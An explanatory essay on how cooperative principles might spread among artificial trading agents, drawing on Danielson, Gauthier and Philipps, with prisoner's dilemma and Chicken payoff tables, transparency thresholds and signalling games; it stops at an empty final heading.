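# Spreading cooperative norms among artificial agents by communicating, testing and copying principles

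## The problem of cooperation and the proposal to copy principles

Artificial agents that work for different owners, such as trading programs or automated negotiators, often have to choose between giving up some gain to help a partner and taking advantage of it. When every agent looks after only its own returns, all of them can end up worse off than necessary. One remedy is an authority that punishes cheats. The Canadian philosopher Peter Danielson proposed another in 1992. He suggested letting each agent act on a principle that other agents can read, testing the principles against one another, and letting agents copy the ones that do well. A principle is the rule by which an agent decides whether to cooperate, given what it knows about its partner, and game theorists call it a strategy. The agents that meet and copy one another make up a population. Danielson worked with very short programs,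 and researchers now try versions of the process on populations of language models.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried out on two colleagues at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker then added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to inform on each other. A second story, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), fits trading agents better. Rose owns a red cap and Bill a blue one, and each likes the colour of the other's cap better. Either of them would be happier still with both caps, and each must decide whether to hand over their cap or keep it without knowing what the other will do.

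Say that a cap is worth 1 to the person who starts with it and 2 to the other. If both hand over, each ends up with a cap worth 2. If both keep, each has 1. If one keeps while the other hands over, the keeper has both caps, worth 3, and the other has nothing. Handing over is cooperation and keeping is defection. The legal philosopher Lothar Philipps used the same numbers for the prisoners in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (1994). Rose's payoff stands first in each cell:

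| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Rose defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bill is going to cooperate, Rose gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If he is going to defect, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection earns her one more either way, so she doesn't need any opinion about Bill to settle on it. Game theorists say that defection dominates cooperation. Bill is in the same position, so both defect, and each goes home with 1 where each could have had 2. Neither can repair this alone, because whoever switched to cooperation would drop from 1 to 0. (An outcome that no player can improve on by changing only their own move is a Nash equilibrium.)

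The problem also arises in larger groups. In *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), the philosopher David Gauthier describes ten people who can each pay $5 for one unit of a public good worth $1 to each of the ten. If all ten pay, each gains $5. But each payment costs the payer $5 and returns only $1 to that payer, whatever the other nine do, so nobody pays and nobody gets anything.

### One meeting or many

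The argument for defection depends on Rose and Bill meeting only once. If they trade every week and neither knows which week will be the last, Rose may lose Bill's cooperation for months by cheating him today. The best-known principle for this repeated game is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the partner's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held for the repeated dilemma. Philipps compares the repeated game to long-standing business relations, in which each side meets its obligations for fear of losing a lucrative connection.

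It matters whether the players know when the series will end. If they know it will stop after ten weeks, the tenth week is an ordinary one-shot dilemma, and both defect. Nothing they do in the ninth week can change that, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier week, back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, requires players to be certain of each other's rationality at every step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people in fact play long series of known length much as they play open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds.

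In the one-shot game, the players have no future trade to protect. Software agents may well play such games, since a program can deal with thousands of strangers and never meet any of them again.

### Where the proposal came from

Danielson combined the work of two people, and took his method from one of them, Axelrod. Axelrod had asked experts to submit their principles as computer programs, which forced them to state each rule exactly. In *The Moral and Ethical Significance of TIT FOR TAT*, Danielson (1986) welcomed this precision as a standard of clarity for moral theory too.

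His goal came from Gauthier. In 1967 Gauthier had written that considerations of advantage could never by themselves justify accepting a real disadvantage. By the 1983 lecture he had decided that he was wrong, and he was careful about what proving it would require. Showing that egoists do badly as a group won't persuade an egoist, who can reply that he made the best choice open to him and is the victim of other people's choices, not his own. To answer him, one has to show that he, individually, would do better by being a different sort of agent.

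Gauthier gave his full answer in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). As MacIntosh summarises it in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards those who share it, because having the disposition brings the highest utility one can practically get from dealing with them. The sociologist Shepley Orr, in a review of *Modeling Rationality, Morality and Evolution* (2000), describes this as a move from choosing actions to choosing dispositions.

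The caps show why that step changes the result. Suppose Bill is a conditional cooperator, who cooperates with any partner who will cooperate with him, and he can tell what sort of agent Rose is before he moves. If Rose is a defector, Bill defects and she gets 1. If she is also a conditional cooperator, both cooperate and she gets 2. As a defector, she can no longer get the payoff of 3 that made defection tempting. The dominance argument compared her two moves while holding Bill's move fixed, but his move now depends on what sort of agent she is.

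An obvious objection is that once Bill has committed himself, nothing seems to stop Rose from changing her mind and keeping her cap. This is a serious difficulty for human beings, who can hardly count on carrying out an intention they formed because it was useful to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds conditional strategies more convincing as an answer to a different problem, designing agents who will do well against many likely partners, and this is how Danielson approached them. Rose's designer chooses a program once, and the program then runs as written, reconsidering its choice only if the designer programmed it to.

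Danielson had most of the plan by 1988. In the notes to *The Visible Hand of Morality* (1988), his review of Gauthier's book, he wrote principles in something close to the programming language Prolog and called for a tournament like Axelrod's, except that the dilemma would not repeat and communication would be central. He admitted that his own preferred principle had not yet faced "the unexpected deviousness that a tournament brings out", and he invited willing opponents to contact him. His book *Artificial Morality* (1992) sides with Gauthier and goes further by promoting the "communication, testing and copying of principles".

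In a later encyclopedia entry, also titled *Artificial Morality*, Danielson recalled the high early hopes that ethics would solve problems that game theory considers impossible, such as cooperation in a one-play dilemma. Danielson had changed the game, as a game theorist could fairly point out, since players in the textbook version do not see each other's strategies. But this is hardly an objection for someone who designs agents, because the designer partly decides whether they can read one another. In a 1996 review of Paul Viminitz's critical article *No Place to Hide*, the philosopher Chris MacDonald makes a related point in Danielson's defence. Danielson claimed that agents could cooperate in this way if they were transparent to each other, and finding agents that hide their principles does not refute that claim. The point is sound, but the builder still has to make the agents transparent.

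### Whether reciprocity counts as morality

Danielson had a philosophical reason for insisting on the one-shot game. As Philipps reports his view, the reciprocity that biologists find among animals, and that tit for tat displays among programs, is merely a mechanism of selfishness. A tit-for-tat player gives something up now to get more back later, which takes patience but no restraint of self-interest. Danielson thought we could learn about moral behaviour from the prisoner's dilemma only if it was played once, with no prospect of future gain. When Rose the conditional cooperator hands her cap to a cooperating Bill, she accepts a payoff of 2 when she could have had 3, and there is no later round in which to make up the difference.

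Philipps liked the approach but objected that "artificial morality" is much too general a term for so narrow a use. Selfishness and morality are connected in so many ways that one word for the whole subject is useful, and reciprocity is one of the biological roots of morality, even if modern morality no longer reduces to it. Danielson's earlier usage partly supports Philipps. In 1986 Danielson had called tit for tat a moral rule, and an equitable one. By "moral" he meant the lower-level rule that a player adopts to serve some higher principle, which might be plain egoism. He was arguing against Anatol Rapoport, the modern champion of tit for tat, who thought its success might be "devoid of ethical overtones".

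Philipps seems to have the better case about the word itself, though the choice of word doesn't affect what a builder does. The underlying distinction is still useful because the two kinds of cooperation break down under different conditions. Agents that cooperate for the sake of future trade have no reason to continue once there is no more trade to come. Those that cooperate on a conditional principle can continue through the last round and with strangers, but their cooperation can break down as soon as they can't tell what kind of agent their partner is. Someone who watches a population cooperate for weeks may not be able to tell which kind of cooperation it is.

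### Communicating, testing and copying

Five trading agents are enough to show how the three operations work. Each agent meets every other agent once, with the payoffs of the cap exchange. One agent is an unconditional cooperator, which hands over to everyone, two are unconditional defectors, which never hand over, and two are conditional cooperators.

The agents test their principles by trading. Before each trade, the partners communicate by showing each other their principles, which they cannot fake. The conditional cooperators use this information to cooperate with each other and with the unconditional cooperator, and to defect against the defectors.

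| Principle | Number of agents | Payoffs from four trades | Score of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 1 | 0 + 0 + 2 + 2 | 4 |
| Unconditional defector | 2 | 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 6 |
| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 | 6 |

Now the agent with the lowest score copies one of the agents with the highest. Defectors and conditional cooperators have tied, so the unconditional cooperator can copy either. Conditional cooperators will score higher in the next round whichever it chooses. If it becomes a conditional cooperator, they get 6 each and defectors get 4. If it becomes a defector, they get 5 each and defectors still get 4. Defectors had tied only by exploiting the unconditional cooperator, and they can no longer do so. From then on, they have a reason to copy the conditional cooperators. Once all five agents are conditional cooperators, each scores 8 a round, compared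 with 4 each if all five were defectors.

Without communication, the same copying does harm, because an agent that knows nothing about its partner can't treat one partner differently from another. If three agents cooperate with everyone and two defect against everyone, the cooperators score 4 each and the defectors 10. The cooperators then copy the defectors, and soon all five defect and score 4. Copying spreads whatever succeeds, and in a one-shot dilemma cooperation succeeds only if agents can tell what kind of partner they have.

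Agents can copy just part of a principle. Orr describes a later essay in which Danielson let strategies borrow parts of other successful strategies, much as genes recombine, whereas the usual tournament only eliminates the losers.

### What makes a principle a norm

A cooperative norm is a principle that produces mutual cooperation, that most of a population holds, and that persists when rival principles appear. A principle can be good at spreading but bad at lasting, or the reverse.

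Five unconditional cooperators score 8 each, the same as five conditional cooperators. If a single defector joins the unconditional cooperators, it scores 3 against each of them, 15 in all, while they still score only 8 each. They then copy the defector, and cooperation ends. Unconditional cooperation was not a norm, even though everyone held the principle and it worked well until the defector arrived. Five conditional cooperators outscore the same defector, with 9 each to its 5.

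Conditional cooperation is hard to start. A single conditional cooperator among four defectors has nobody to cooperate with, so all five agents score 4 and none has a reason to copy it. With two conditional cooperators among three defectors, the cooperators score 5 and the defectors 4, and the principle can begin to spread. So a principle that would be secure once established may never spread unless a second agent happens to hold it or somebody introduces an agent that does.

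Danielson's encyclopedia entry gives a further reason to ask how a principle spread. Infinitely many strategies are equilibria of the repeated dilemma, meaning that it is rational to play them if enough others do, and he counts each as "a feasible moral norm". Proving that a principle would last therefore doesn't explain why a population holds it rather than another. To explain that, one needs to know which principles were present at the start, who met whom, and whom the losers copied.

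Anyone who builds such a population has to settle all of this in advance, along with how agents show their principles and what happens when a new defector arrives. Someone judging the finished simulation has to infer from the result why the agents cooperated. They may have cooperated from the first round, before any copying took place, or because they expected to meet again. The programmer may also have built the outcome in without noticing. Danielson himself concedes that artificial morality is open to the main criticism of all simulation, which is that the assumptions are inside the program, where they are hard to identify and criticise. The five traders, for example, are assumed to read each other without error. The result follows arithmetically from that assumption, so running more rounds would not show whether real agents can read each other that well.

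## Writing principles as programs

A person can resolve to be fair to fair people and decide later who counts as fair, but a programmer has to settle this in advance because the program must produce a move against any partner it meets. Danielson wrote his principles in Prolog, a language in which the programmer lists facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. *Rational Choice for Machines* (1997), a critical notice of his book in the journal *Dialogue*, quotes his remark, made while noting some of Prolog's limits, that the language "goes a remarkable way towards that philosophical dream, the automatic argument testing machine".

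Axelrod's contestants wrote programs too, but theirs took the partner's past moves as input, and there are no past moves when two agents play only once. Danielson's agents take the partner's program as input instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such an agent as a program that other programs can read and execute. Bill's program can run Rose's twice, once assuming that Bill hands over his cap and once assuming that he keeps it, and then choose his move based on both results. This requires transparency, which means that agents can read one another's principles without error.

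### Four agents and their payoffs

Four agents are enough to explain Danielson's disagreement with Gauthier. The unconditional cooperator and the unconditional defector ignore their partner's program, while the other two read it before choosing a move.

If Bill is a conditional cooperator, the agent Gauthier proposed, he checks only whether Rose would hand over her cap if he handed over his. If he is a reciprocal cooperator, the agent Danielson proposed, he also checks whether Rose would keep her cap if he kept his, and he cooperates only if both are true.

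The extra check identifies unconditional cooperators. If Rose is one, she would give Bill her cap even if he kept his. Bill trades fairly with her if he is a conditional cooperator, but takes her cap and gives her nothing if he is a reciprocal cooperator. Danielson thought Gauthier's account of rationality had a gap here, since a self-interested agent has no reason to cooperate with a partner who will cooperate anyway. Philipps illustrates the difference with two merchants, neither of whom gives goods away. The conditional cooperator always sells at a fair price, but the reciprocal cooperator does so only if the customer bargains for it.

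The table gives each agent's earnings, calculated from the payoffs of the cap exchange, against each of the four agents, including a copy of itself. Each row shows the earnings of the agent on the left. The figures assume that conditional and reciprocal cooperators succeed in cooperating among themselves.

| | Unconditional cooperator | Unconditional defector | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator | Total |
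|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The bottom two rows differ in a single cell: against an unconditional cooperator, the reciprocal cooperator earns 3 and the conditional cooperator earns 2. If nobody in the population cooperates unconditionally, the first column disappears, and conditional and reciprocal cooperators earn 5 each while the defector earns 3. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator therefore does better than Gauthier's conditional cooperator only when there are unconditional cooperators to exploit.

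Each total also includes just one meeting with each type. In a population of ninety defectors and ten others, nearly every meeting would be with a defector (the second column), where every agent except the unconditional cooperator earns the same. How the four agents' shares change from there depends on who copies whom.

In *No Place to Hide*, the *Dialogue* article that MacDonald reviewed, Paul Viminitz summarizes the view Danielson shares with Gauthier as the claim that nice guys finish first, though he notes Danielson's proviso that these are "not necessarily the nicest guys". The table supports this proviso, since the most generous agent comes last, below the defector.

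### Levels of reflection

Philipps noticed a structural difference between the two principles that Gauthier and Danielson had largely overlooked in their argument. He sorted principles into "levels of reflection" according to how much an agent takes into account about its partner.

At level zero the agent takes nothing into account, so there are only two possibilities, to cooperate or to defect. At level one it responds to the act it expects from its partner. The partner has two possible acts and the agent has two possible responses to each, which makes four rules: always cooperate, do the same as the partner, do the opposite, and always defect. At level two the agent responds to the partner's level-one rule. With two possible responses to each of four rules, there are 2⁴, or 16, ways to do it. At level three there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536. (Level four would have 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ rules, a number nearly twenty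 thousand digits long.)

Gauthier's principle is a level-one rule that amounts to doing the same as the partner. Danielson's principle cannot be a level-one rule, because it treats unconditional and conditional cooperators differently. At level one, an agent knows only what its partner is about to do, and both kinds of cooperator may be about to cooperate. To tell them apart, the agent has to know how each would have responded to a defection, which it can learn only from the partner's rule.

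A rule from any level can be rewritten at a higher one, so it is possible to set the two principles side by side at level two:

| Partner's level-one rule | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |
| Do the same | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Do the opposite | Defect | Defect |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect |

Philipps also showed how a computer could breed one principle from others using a genetic algorithm, a search method that cuts up successful solutions and recombines the pieces. Each level-one rule can be written as two letters, the response to a cooperating partner followed by the response to a defecting one, so always cooperating is CC and always defecting is DD. Swapping their second letters produces CD, which is Gauthier's rule, and DC, which does the opposite of whatever the partner does. At level two, these rules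 have four letters, in the order of the table's rows. Gauthier's rule is CCDD and its opposite is DDCC. Cutting both after the first letter and exchanging the ends produces DCDD, which is Danielson's principle, and CDCC, which Philipps expected to fail.

Philipps thought this notation clearer than Danielson's Prolog. A Prolog program will run, but a reader can't see at a glance what it does, whereas a string of letters shows the rule's level, whether it covers every case and how closely it is related to another rule. This helps anyone who wants to inspect a principle before releasing it, but only at low levels, since a level-three rule already needs sixteen letters. Nigel Howard's work anticipated at least the levels, though Philipps believed his approach was new. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard was probably the first to study such conditional strategies systematically.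 Danielson didn't restrict his agents to any such hierarchy, so he could pair any program with any other, which caused problems of its own.

### When each waits for the other

The payoff table assumed that two reciprocal cooperators manage to cooperate, but their principle alone doesn't ensure it.

Philipps found that if Rose and Bill are both conditional cooperators, either can safely hand over first, because the other will follow. Rose can also safely hand over first if she is a reciprocal cooperator and Bill is a conditional one, for the same reason. But if both are reciprocal cooperators, neither can safely hand over first. If Rose did, her cooperation would no longer depend on what Bill does, so he would exploit her as he would an unconditional cooperator. Rose can foresee this by reading his program, so she waits for him to go first, while he waits for her.

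If the trade then fails and both keep their caps, each earns 1 instead of the 2 shown in the table. The reciprocal cooperator's total drops from 8 to 7, the same as the conditional cooperator's. In a population of only reciprocal cooperators, every trade would fail, and they would do no better than defectors.

Programs that run one another can get stuck even sooner. Bill's program predicts Rose's move by running hers. But her program predicts Bill's move by running his, which runs hers again, so neither ever produces a move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such pairs "incoherent". Two conditional cooperators can get stuck in the same loop, despite what Philipps says about them, because his solution requires one to move first and neither program moves until it has finished running the other.

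Some pairs of rules have a logical problem that more computing power would not solve. If Rose always does the same as Bill and Bill always does the opposite of Rose, no combination of moves satisfies both rules. If each does the same as the other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rules, which don't determine which of the two occurs.

Howard avoided these difficulties by having the two players reason at different levels. One player picks a rule about acts, and the other picks a rule about those rules. In the cap exchange, suppose Bill's rule is to do whatever Rose does. Rose's rule is to cooperate with an agent that follows Bill's rule and defect against all others, which is in effect Danielson's principle. They both cooperate and earn 2 each, and neither can gain by changing. If Bill switches to always defecting, Rose defects and he earns 1. If he switches to always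 cooperating, or to doing the opposite of Rose, she defects while he cooperates and he earns nothing. If Rose defects while Bill keeps his rule, he defects too and she earns 1. The pair of rules is therefore a Nash equilibrium in which both players cooperate, which the ordinary one-shot dilemma does not have.

But somebody has to decide which of the two is Bill and which is Rose, and strangers who meet once have no obvious way to do it. Where agents copy successful principles, this problem gets worse as the reciprocal cooperator spreads, because it meets another reciprocal cooperator more often.

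According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Danielson worked around the problem by programming approximate versions of the conditional cooperator and the reciprocal cooperator, each of which cooperates with copies of itself. His conditional cooperator still can't produce a move against every conceivable partner, but it can against the familiar ones, and it scores well against them.

Philipps suggested that two agents following the same principle should cooperate by default when that principle doesn't settle what they should do, and noted that Danielson had already proposed a more restricted version of this rule in his book. Two unconditional defectors still defect, because their principle does settle what they should do. The default is safe for reciprocal cooperators, even though they are inclined to exploit. Rose applies it only when Bill has the same principle, including the default,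 so if she hands over her cap, he does too.

Philipps first considered Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow, but he found it too unclear to program. On one reading, it demands only that everyone could follow the principle without contradiction. That reading would allow Rose and Bill to both keep their caps, since doing so involves no contradiction, even though it leaves them worse off. Philipps pointed out that Hegel had used much the same argument against Kant. He settled instead on the saying that birds of a feather flock together, which is easy to formalise but, as he admitted, morally ambiguous.

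A programmer who adopts the default still has to say when two principles are the same. Comparing the text of the programs is quick, but two designers can write reciprocal cooperators that behave identically and differ in a variable name. Their agents would fail the comparison and go back to waiting for each other. (Later researchers avoided this with programs that look for proofs about each other's behaviour.)

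Danielson later concluded, by a diagonal argument, that there is no unique reciprocal strategy. Georg Cantor had used this technique in 1891 to show that no list can contain every infinite sequence of two symbols. Applied to principles, the argument roughly starts with any list of them and a square table showing each principle's move against every principle on the list. Reversing every move on the diagonal, where each principle meets itself, gives a principle that isn't on the list, because it differs from each listed principle in at least one move.

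For the four agents above, the diagonal runs cooperate, defect, cooperate, cooperate. Reversing it gives an agent that cooperates with unconditional defectors and defects against everyone else. Nobody would want such an agent, but it wasn't on the list, and a longer list would still be missing another. So a designer can't fully specify a reciprocal cooperator by listing the right response to every possible partner. Two designers may agree about every partner on their list and still write programs that respond differently to one neither of them thought of. Either program could fairly be called the reciprocal cooperator, and the two might not cooperate with each other.

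### The "moral monster"

Gauthier objected to the reciprocal cooperator on moral grounds. According to Philipps, Gauthier told Danielson that an agent who exploits the unconditionally generous is a "moral monster". Danielson devoted a chapter of *Artificial Morality* to this charge, though he could have answered that he was only studying which principles benefit the agents that follow them.

Philipps reports his reply as an argument about populations. Conditional cooperators support each other, and they also support unconditional cooperators by trading fairly with them. Defectors survive by exploiting unconditional cooperators, so conditional cooperators indirectly help defectors survive. A society of reciprocal cooperators would push out both unconditional cooperators and defectors.

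The cap payoffs allow a rough check. Take a society of unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and one of the two conditional types, and again count one meeting with each type, including one's own:

| | With conditional cooperators | With reciprocal cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 4 | 2 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 5 | 5 |
| **Conditional or reciprocal cooperator** | 5 | 6 |

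Danielson is right that it makes a difference, since conditional cooperators only tie with defectors, while reciprocal cooperators beat them. But defectors earn 5 in both societies, so the reciprocal cooperators take nothing from them. Only the unconditional cooperators lose, and their earnings drop by half. Defectors will lose their income later, once the unconditional cooperators have gone or changed their behavior.

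Unconditional cooperators also score lowest in the society with conditional cooperators, so they have a reason to change their principle there too, as long as defectors remain. Danielson's argument is strongest once the defectors have gone. Conditional and unconditional cooperators then earn 2 in every meeting, so nothing keeps the number of unconditional cooperators low, and it may drift upwards until a new defector finds many of them to exploit. Reciprocal cooperators would keep exploiting unconditional cooperators even without defectors, which would keep their number low.

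Philipps thought that the reply failed morally. His first example came from an article by Gauthier, in which a farmer kills all the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes will have nothing to eat. Applied to people, Philipps wrote, this becomes a policy of eliminating the careless to reduce the income of profiteers, or of getting rid of asylum seekers so that neo-Nazis have nobody to attack. He argued that picturing real people in these roles shows that the attempt to deduce morality from rationality has failed.

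However, he didn't dismiss Danielson's reasoning as a game, because people use the same pattern of argument in earnest. In the eighteenth century, Jeremy Bentham defended usury by arguing that usurers, like pikes among carp, shake people out of their sluggishness and teach them to look after themselves. Bentham's book was influential in Germany, where liberals abolished the punishment for usury. The criminal code of 1871 didn't mention usury at first, but was soon changed to include it.

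When one program exploits another, people can be hurt, because the agents work for owners. If Rose's agent is an unconditional cooperator, Rose loses a cap, perhaps because she bought a badly designed agent or trusted a default setting. A designer who releases reciprocal cooperators has decided that Rose should bear that loss.

In his later encyclopedia entry *Artificial Morality*, Danielson reported that experiments and simulations in the field commonly give more importance to reciprocity and fairness and less to altruism. He added that most human subjects will carry out threats to punish unfair behaviour even when doing so is irrational. These findings count against unconditional cooperation, but they give much less support to exploiting unconditional cooperators. Gauthier's conditional cooperator is also a reciprocator in this broad sense, since it refuses to cooperate with defectors,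 yet it does not exploit unconditional cooperators.

Philipps's second objection applies even if one cares only about rationality. Reciprocal cooperators have to distrust each other because each is ready to exploit the other. An agent that deliberately passes up some chances to exploit may do better, because partners can then trust it. Philipps compared the readiness to exploit with haggling, which takes time and brings business to a standstill. The sociologist Max Weber had pointed out that department stores in the United States prospered because customers could rely on getting the lowest feasible price without bargaining. Weber said this very profitable practice began for religious and moral reasons.

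This led Philipps to a more general doubt about Danielson's hope of finding the point where morality and rationality coincide. Philipps suspected that no such point would last, because an agent can always go up a level of reflection, where the two will diverge again. For example, somebody who regards Danielson's agent as a monster can write a level-three rule that defects against reciprocal cooperators and cooperates with everyone else. Defectors could easily exploit this rule, and Philipps thought it could survive only with the support of other rules, in a kind of division of labour. But it is still a possible principle, and somebody might write a level-four rule in response.

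Philipps offered this as a hypothesis and said that a formal proof would be an important philosophical insight. Without one, some principle might still do well at every level. His examples show that the reciprocal cooperator's lead is less secure than it looks in the payoff table, because it depends on a supply of victims and on a solution to the waiting problem. He concluded that designers should judge the rules by moral standards from outside the simulation and breed the ones they approve of, while making sure those rules are tough enough to survive competition.

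### A different game

Everything so far has assumed a prisoner's dilemma. Danielson insisted, and Philipps agreed, that the game of Chicken is just as important for morality. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses face. If neither swerves, both are likely to die, so mutual defection is the worst outcome for both drivers, and cooperating alone is only the second worst.

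Philipps gives the example of two Dutch farmers behind a dike as a storm tide approaches. If both reinforce the dike, it holds and neither loses much time. If only one does, it still holds, but he loses far more working time while his neighbour makes money. If neither does, both farms flood. To compare this game with the cap exchange, we can keep the same four payoffs but swap the lowest two, so that a lone cooperator earns 1 and two defectors earn nothing.

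This changes how an agent should treat a defector. In the cap exchange, Rose loses by cooperating with someone who is sure to defect, but a farmer who is sure that his neighbour won't help does best to repair the dike alone. As Philipps puts it, the best way to get a partner to cooperate is with promises in a prisoner's dilemma and with threats in Chicken.

The agents that profit are the ones he calls bullies, who are tough with the soft and soft with the tough. The simplest bully does the opposite of what it expects its partner to do. This works until two bullies meet, when neither can tell whether the other will turn out to be soft or tough. One of them can break the deadlock by moving up to level two and reading the other's rule. Philipps's "second degree bully" defects against unconditional cooperators and simple bullies, and cooperates with conditional cooperators and unconditional defectors.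 Its string is DCDC, which differs from Danielson's reciprocal cooperator only in the last letter. (If both bullies move up to level two, they are deadlocked again.)

To see how much that letter matters, let five agents each meet an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector and a conditional cooperator. These totals, too, are arithmetic from the payoffs:

| Agent | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
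|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 4 | 5 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 5 | 3 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 5 | 4 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 6 | 5 |
| **Second-degree bully** | 5 | 6 |

In Chicken the bully overtakes the reciprocal cooperator by giving way to defectors. The unconditional cooperator, which came last in the prisoner's dilemma, now earns more than the conditional cooperator, because refusing to cooperate with a defector floods both farms. Philipps found this disturbing. He calls the agent that defects against defectors the Reliable in a prisoner's dilemma but the Righteous in Chicken, where it is like a driver who enters a junction on a green light although he can see another car coming. Philipps thought lawmakers might have more reason to interfere in situations that resemble Chicken, since fewer kinds of behaviour there are both moral and rational.

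In some dilemmas, several arrangements would also benefit both sides, and the players need a way to choose one before they can cooperate. A note in *Rational Choice for Machines* recommends studying these cases. None of the agents above could make that choice, since each has only two moves and can't negotiate about how to share a gain.

A designer who doesn't know which games or partners an agent will face therefore can't pick the best principle in advance. Danielson seems to have accepted this. Late in his book, in a passage quoted in the same critical notice, he says that what best serves a player's interests lies "in the manner in which he chooses these principles", rather than in particular acts or even in the principles themselves.

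## Letting agents show their principles

The discussion of the four agents has so far assumed that Rose's program could read Bill's without error. A builder has to make this possible, and the available methods differ in how much they reveal. Agents can give each other a signal that takes no resources to send and has no meaning of its own, such as a coloured badge. They can state in plain language what they are going to do, which reveals more but may be untrue. Or they can share their code, which reveals the whole principle if the partner understands it and the agent really runs it.

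None of these has to work perfectly. Gauthier worked out how well agents need to read each other's principles, which depends on the payoffs and on who else is in the population.

### How accurate the reading has to be

Gauthier didn't assume that people are transparent. In *Morals by Agreement* he called them translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, though not with certainty. He gave exploiting a partner a utility of 1 and being exploited a utility of 0. In his numerical example, non-cooperation is worth 1/3 to each side and mutual cooperation 2/3. These are the payoffs of the cap exchange divided by three, so the derivation works equally well in caps. It needs three quantities:

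- *r* is the share of conditional cooperators in the population, where everyone else is a defector.
- *p* is the chance that two conditional cooperators who meet will recognise each other and trade.
- *q* is the chance that a defector who meets a conditional cooperator will succeed in exploiting it.

Everybody starts with 1, the value of the cap they keep if no trade takes place. A conditional cooperator meets another with probability *r*, and with probability *p* they trade and it gains 1. It meets a defector with probability 1 − *r*, and with probability *q* it hands over its cap for nothing and loses 1. A defector gains only by exploiting a conditional cooperator, which happens with probability *rq* and brings it an extra 2. The average payoffs are therefore:

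Conditional cooperator: 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

Defector: 1 + 2*rq*

The first is larger when *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 2*rq*, which simplifies to *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*. If half the population are conditional cooperators, the chance of mutual recognition must be more than three times the chance of being exploited. The threshold rises to eleven times if a tenth of the population are conditional cooperators, and falls to about 2.1 times if nine tenths are.

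The requirement gets much stricter when there is less to gain from cooperating. If a successful trade gave each side 1.25 instead of 2, *p* would have to be more than twelve times *q* in an evenly split population.

A builder can make conditional cooperators more suspicious, which lowers *q* but also lowers *p*, because they will turn away some honest partners. In an evenly split population with the original payoffs, lowering both by one percentage point leaves the cooperators' earnings unchanged but increases their lead over the defectors, who earn less from exploiting them. If agents copy whoever scores best, the lead matters more than the earnings, and it would be worth giving up nearly three points of *p* to lower *q* by one point.

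Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, objected that Gauthier's account doesn't explain how people come to internalise such a disposition. Software designers avoid this difficulty by writing the disposition into the program.

Danielson added that gathering information lowers an agent's payoff. Suppose reading a partner lowers it by 0.1, a tenth of what a cap is worth to its first owner. Conditional cooperators who read perfectly then earn 0.9 + *r* against the defectors' 1, so they do better only if they make up more than a tenth of the population. Once the defectors have gone, each conditional cooperator earns 1.9, because it keeps checking partners who are all honest, while an unconditional cooperator among them earns 2. Agents therefore have a reason to stop checking, and those that stop will be defenceless against the next defector.

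### Signals that cost nothing

The economist Arthur Robson showed in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (1990) how a signal he called the secret handshake could start cooperation among defectors.

Imagine a hundred agents who each meet all the others once. Ninety-eight are plain defectors. Only the other two wear blue badges, and they hand over their caps only to agents with a blue badge. Each defector earns 1 per meeting, for a total of 99. Each badge wearer earns 1 from each of the 98 defectors and 2 from the other badge wearer, for a total of 100. The lead is tiny, but agents who copy the top scorers will adopt the badge and its rule. When everyone has done so, each agent earns 198.

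Then one agent keeps the badge but stops handing over its cap. It earns 3 from each of the other 99, or 297, while they earn 196 each. The others copy the mimic until all hundred badge wearers defect and earn 99 each again. Two agents with a green badge could start cooperation again, as long as the mimics haven't begun wearing green.

The mimic succeeds because a player in a prisoner's dilemma does better by defecting against a cooperator, which isn't true in a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, and either can leave to catch a hare alone, which is safe but worth less. A hunter who signals "stag" and then goes after a hare loses his share of the stag, so the secret handshake can lead to lasting cooperation.

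The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied such games in *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information* (2002). He let players exchange signals with no prior meaning before they moved, and tracked how the population changed. With signals, more starting populations ended up hunting stag. In those cases, the signals helped players predict each other's moves while the population was changing, but no longer helped once everybody hunted stag. Someone who examined only the final population could easily conclude that the signals had never mattered.

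Francisco Santos, Jorge Pacheco and Skyrms returned to the question with a finite population in *Co-evolution of Pre-Play Signaling and Cooperation* (2011). In such a model, a principle consists of a signal to send and a response to each signal that a partner might send. Two signals allow eight principles, and three allow twenty-four. They calculated how much of the time the population would spend in each state, and found that cooperative principles did better when more signals were available. As with the badges, this may be because cooperators can recover sooner after mimics ruin one signal if there are many others that the mimics don't yet use.

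A population can cooperate in this way for much of its history without having a cooperative norm, because a rival eventually replaces each handshake. A builder can use a signal that doesn't lower the sender's payoff to start cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but something harder to fake then has to take its place.

### Statements in plain language

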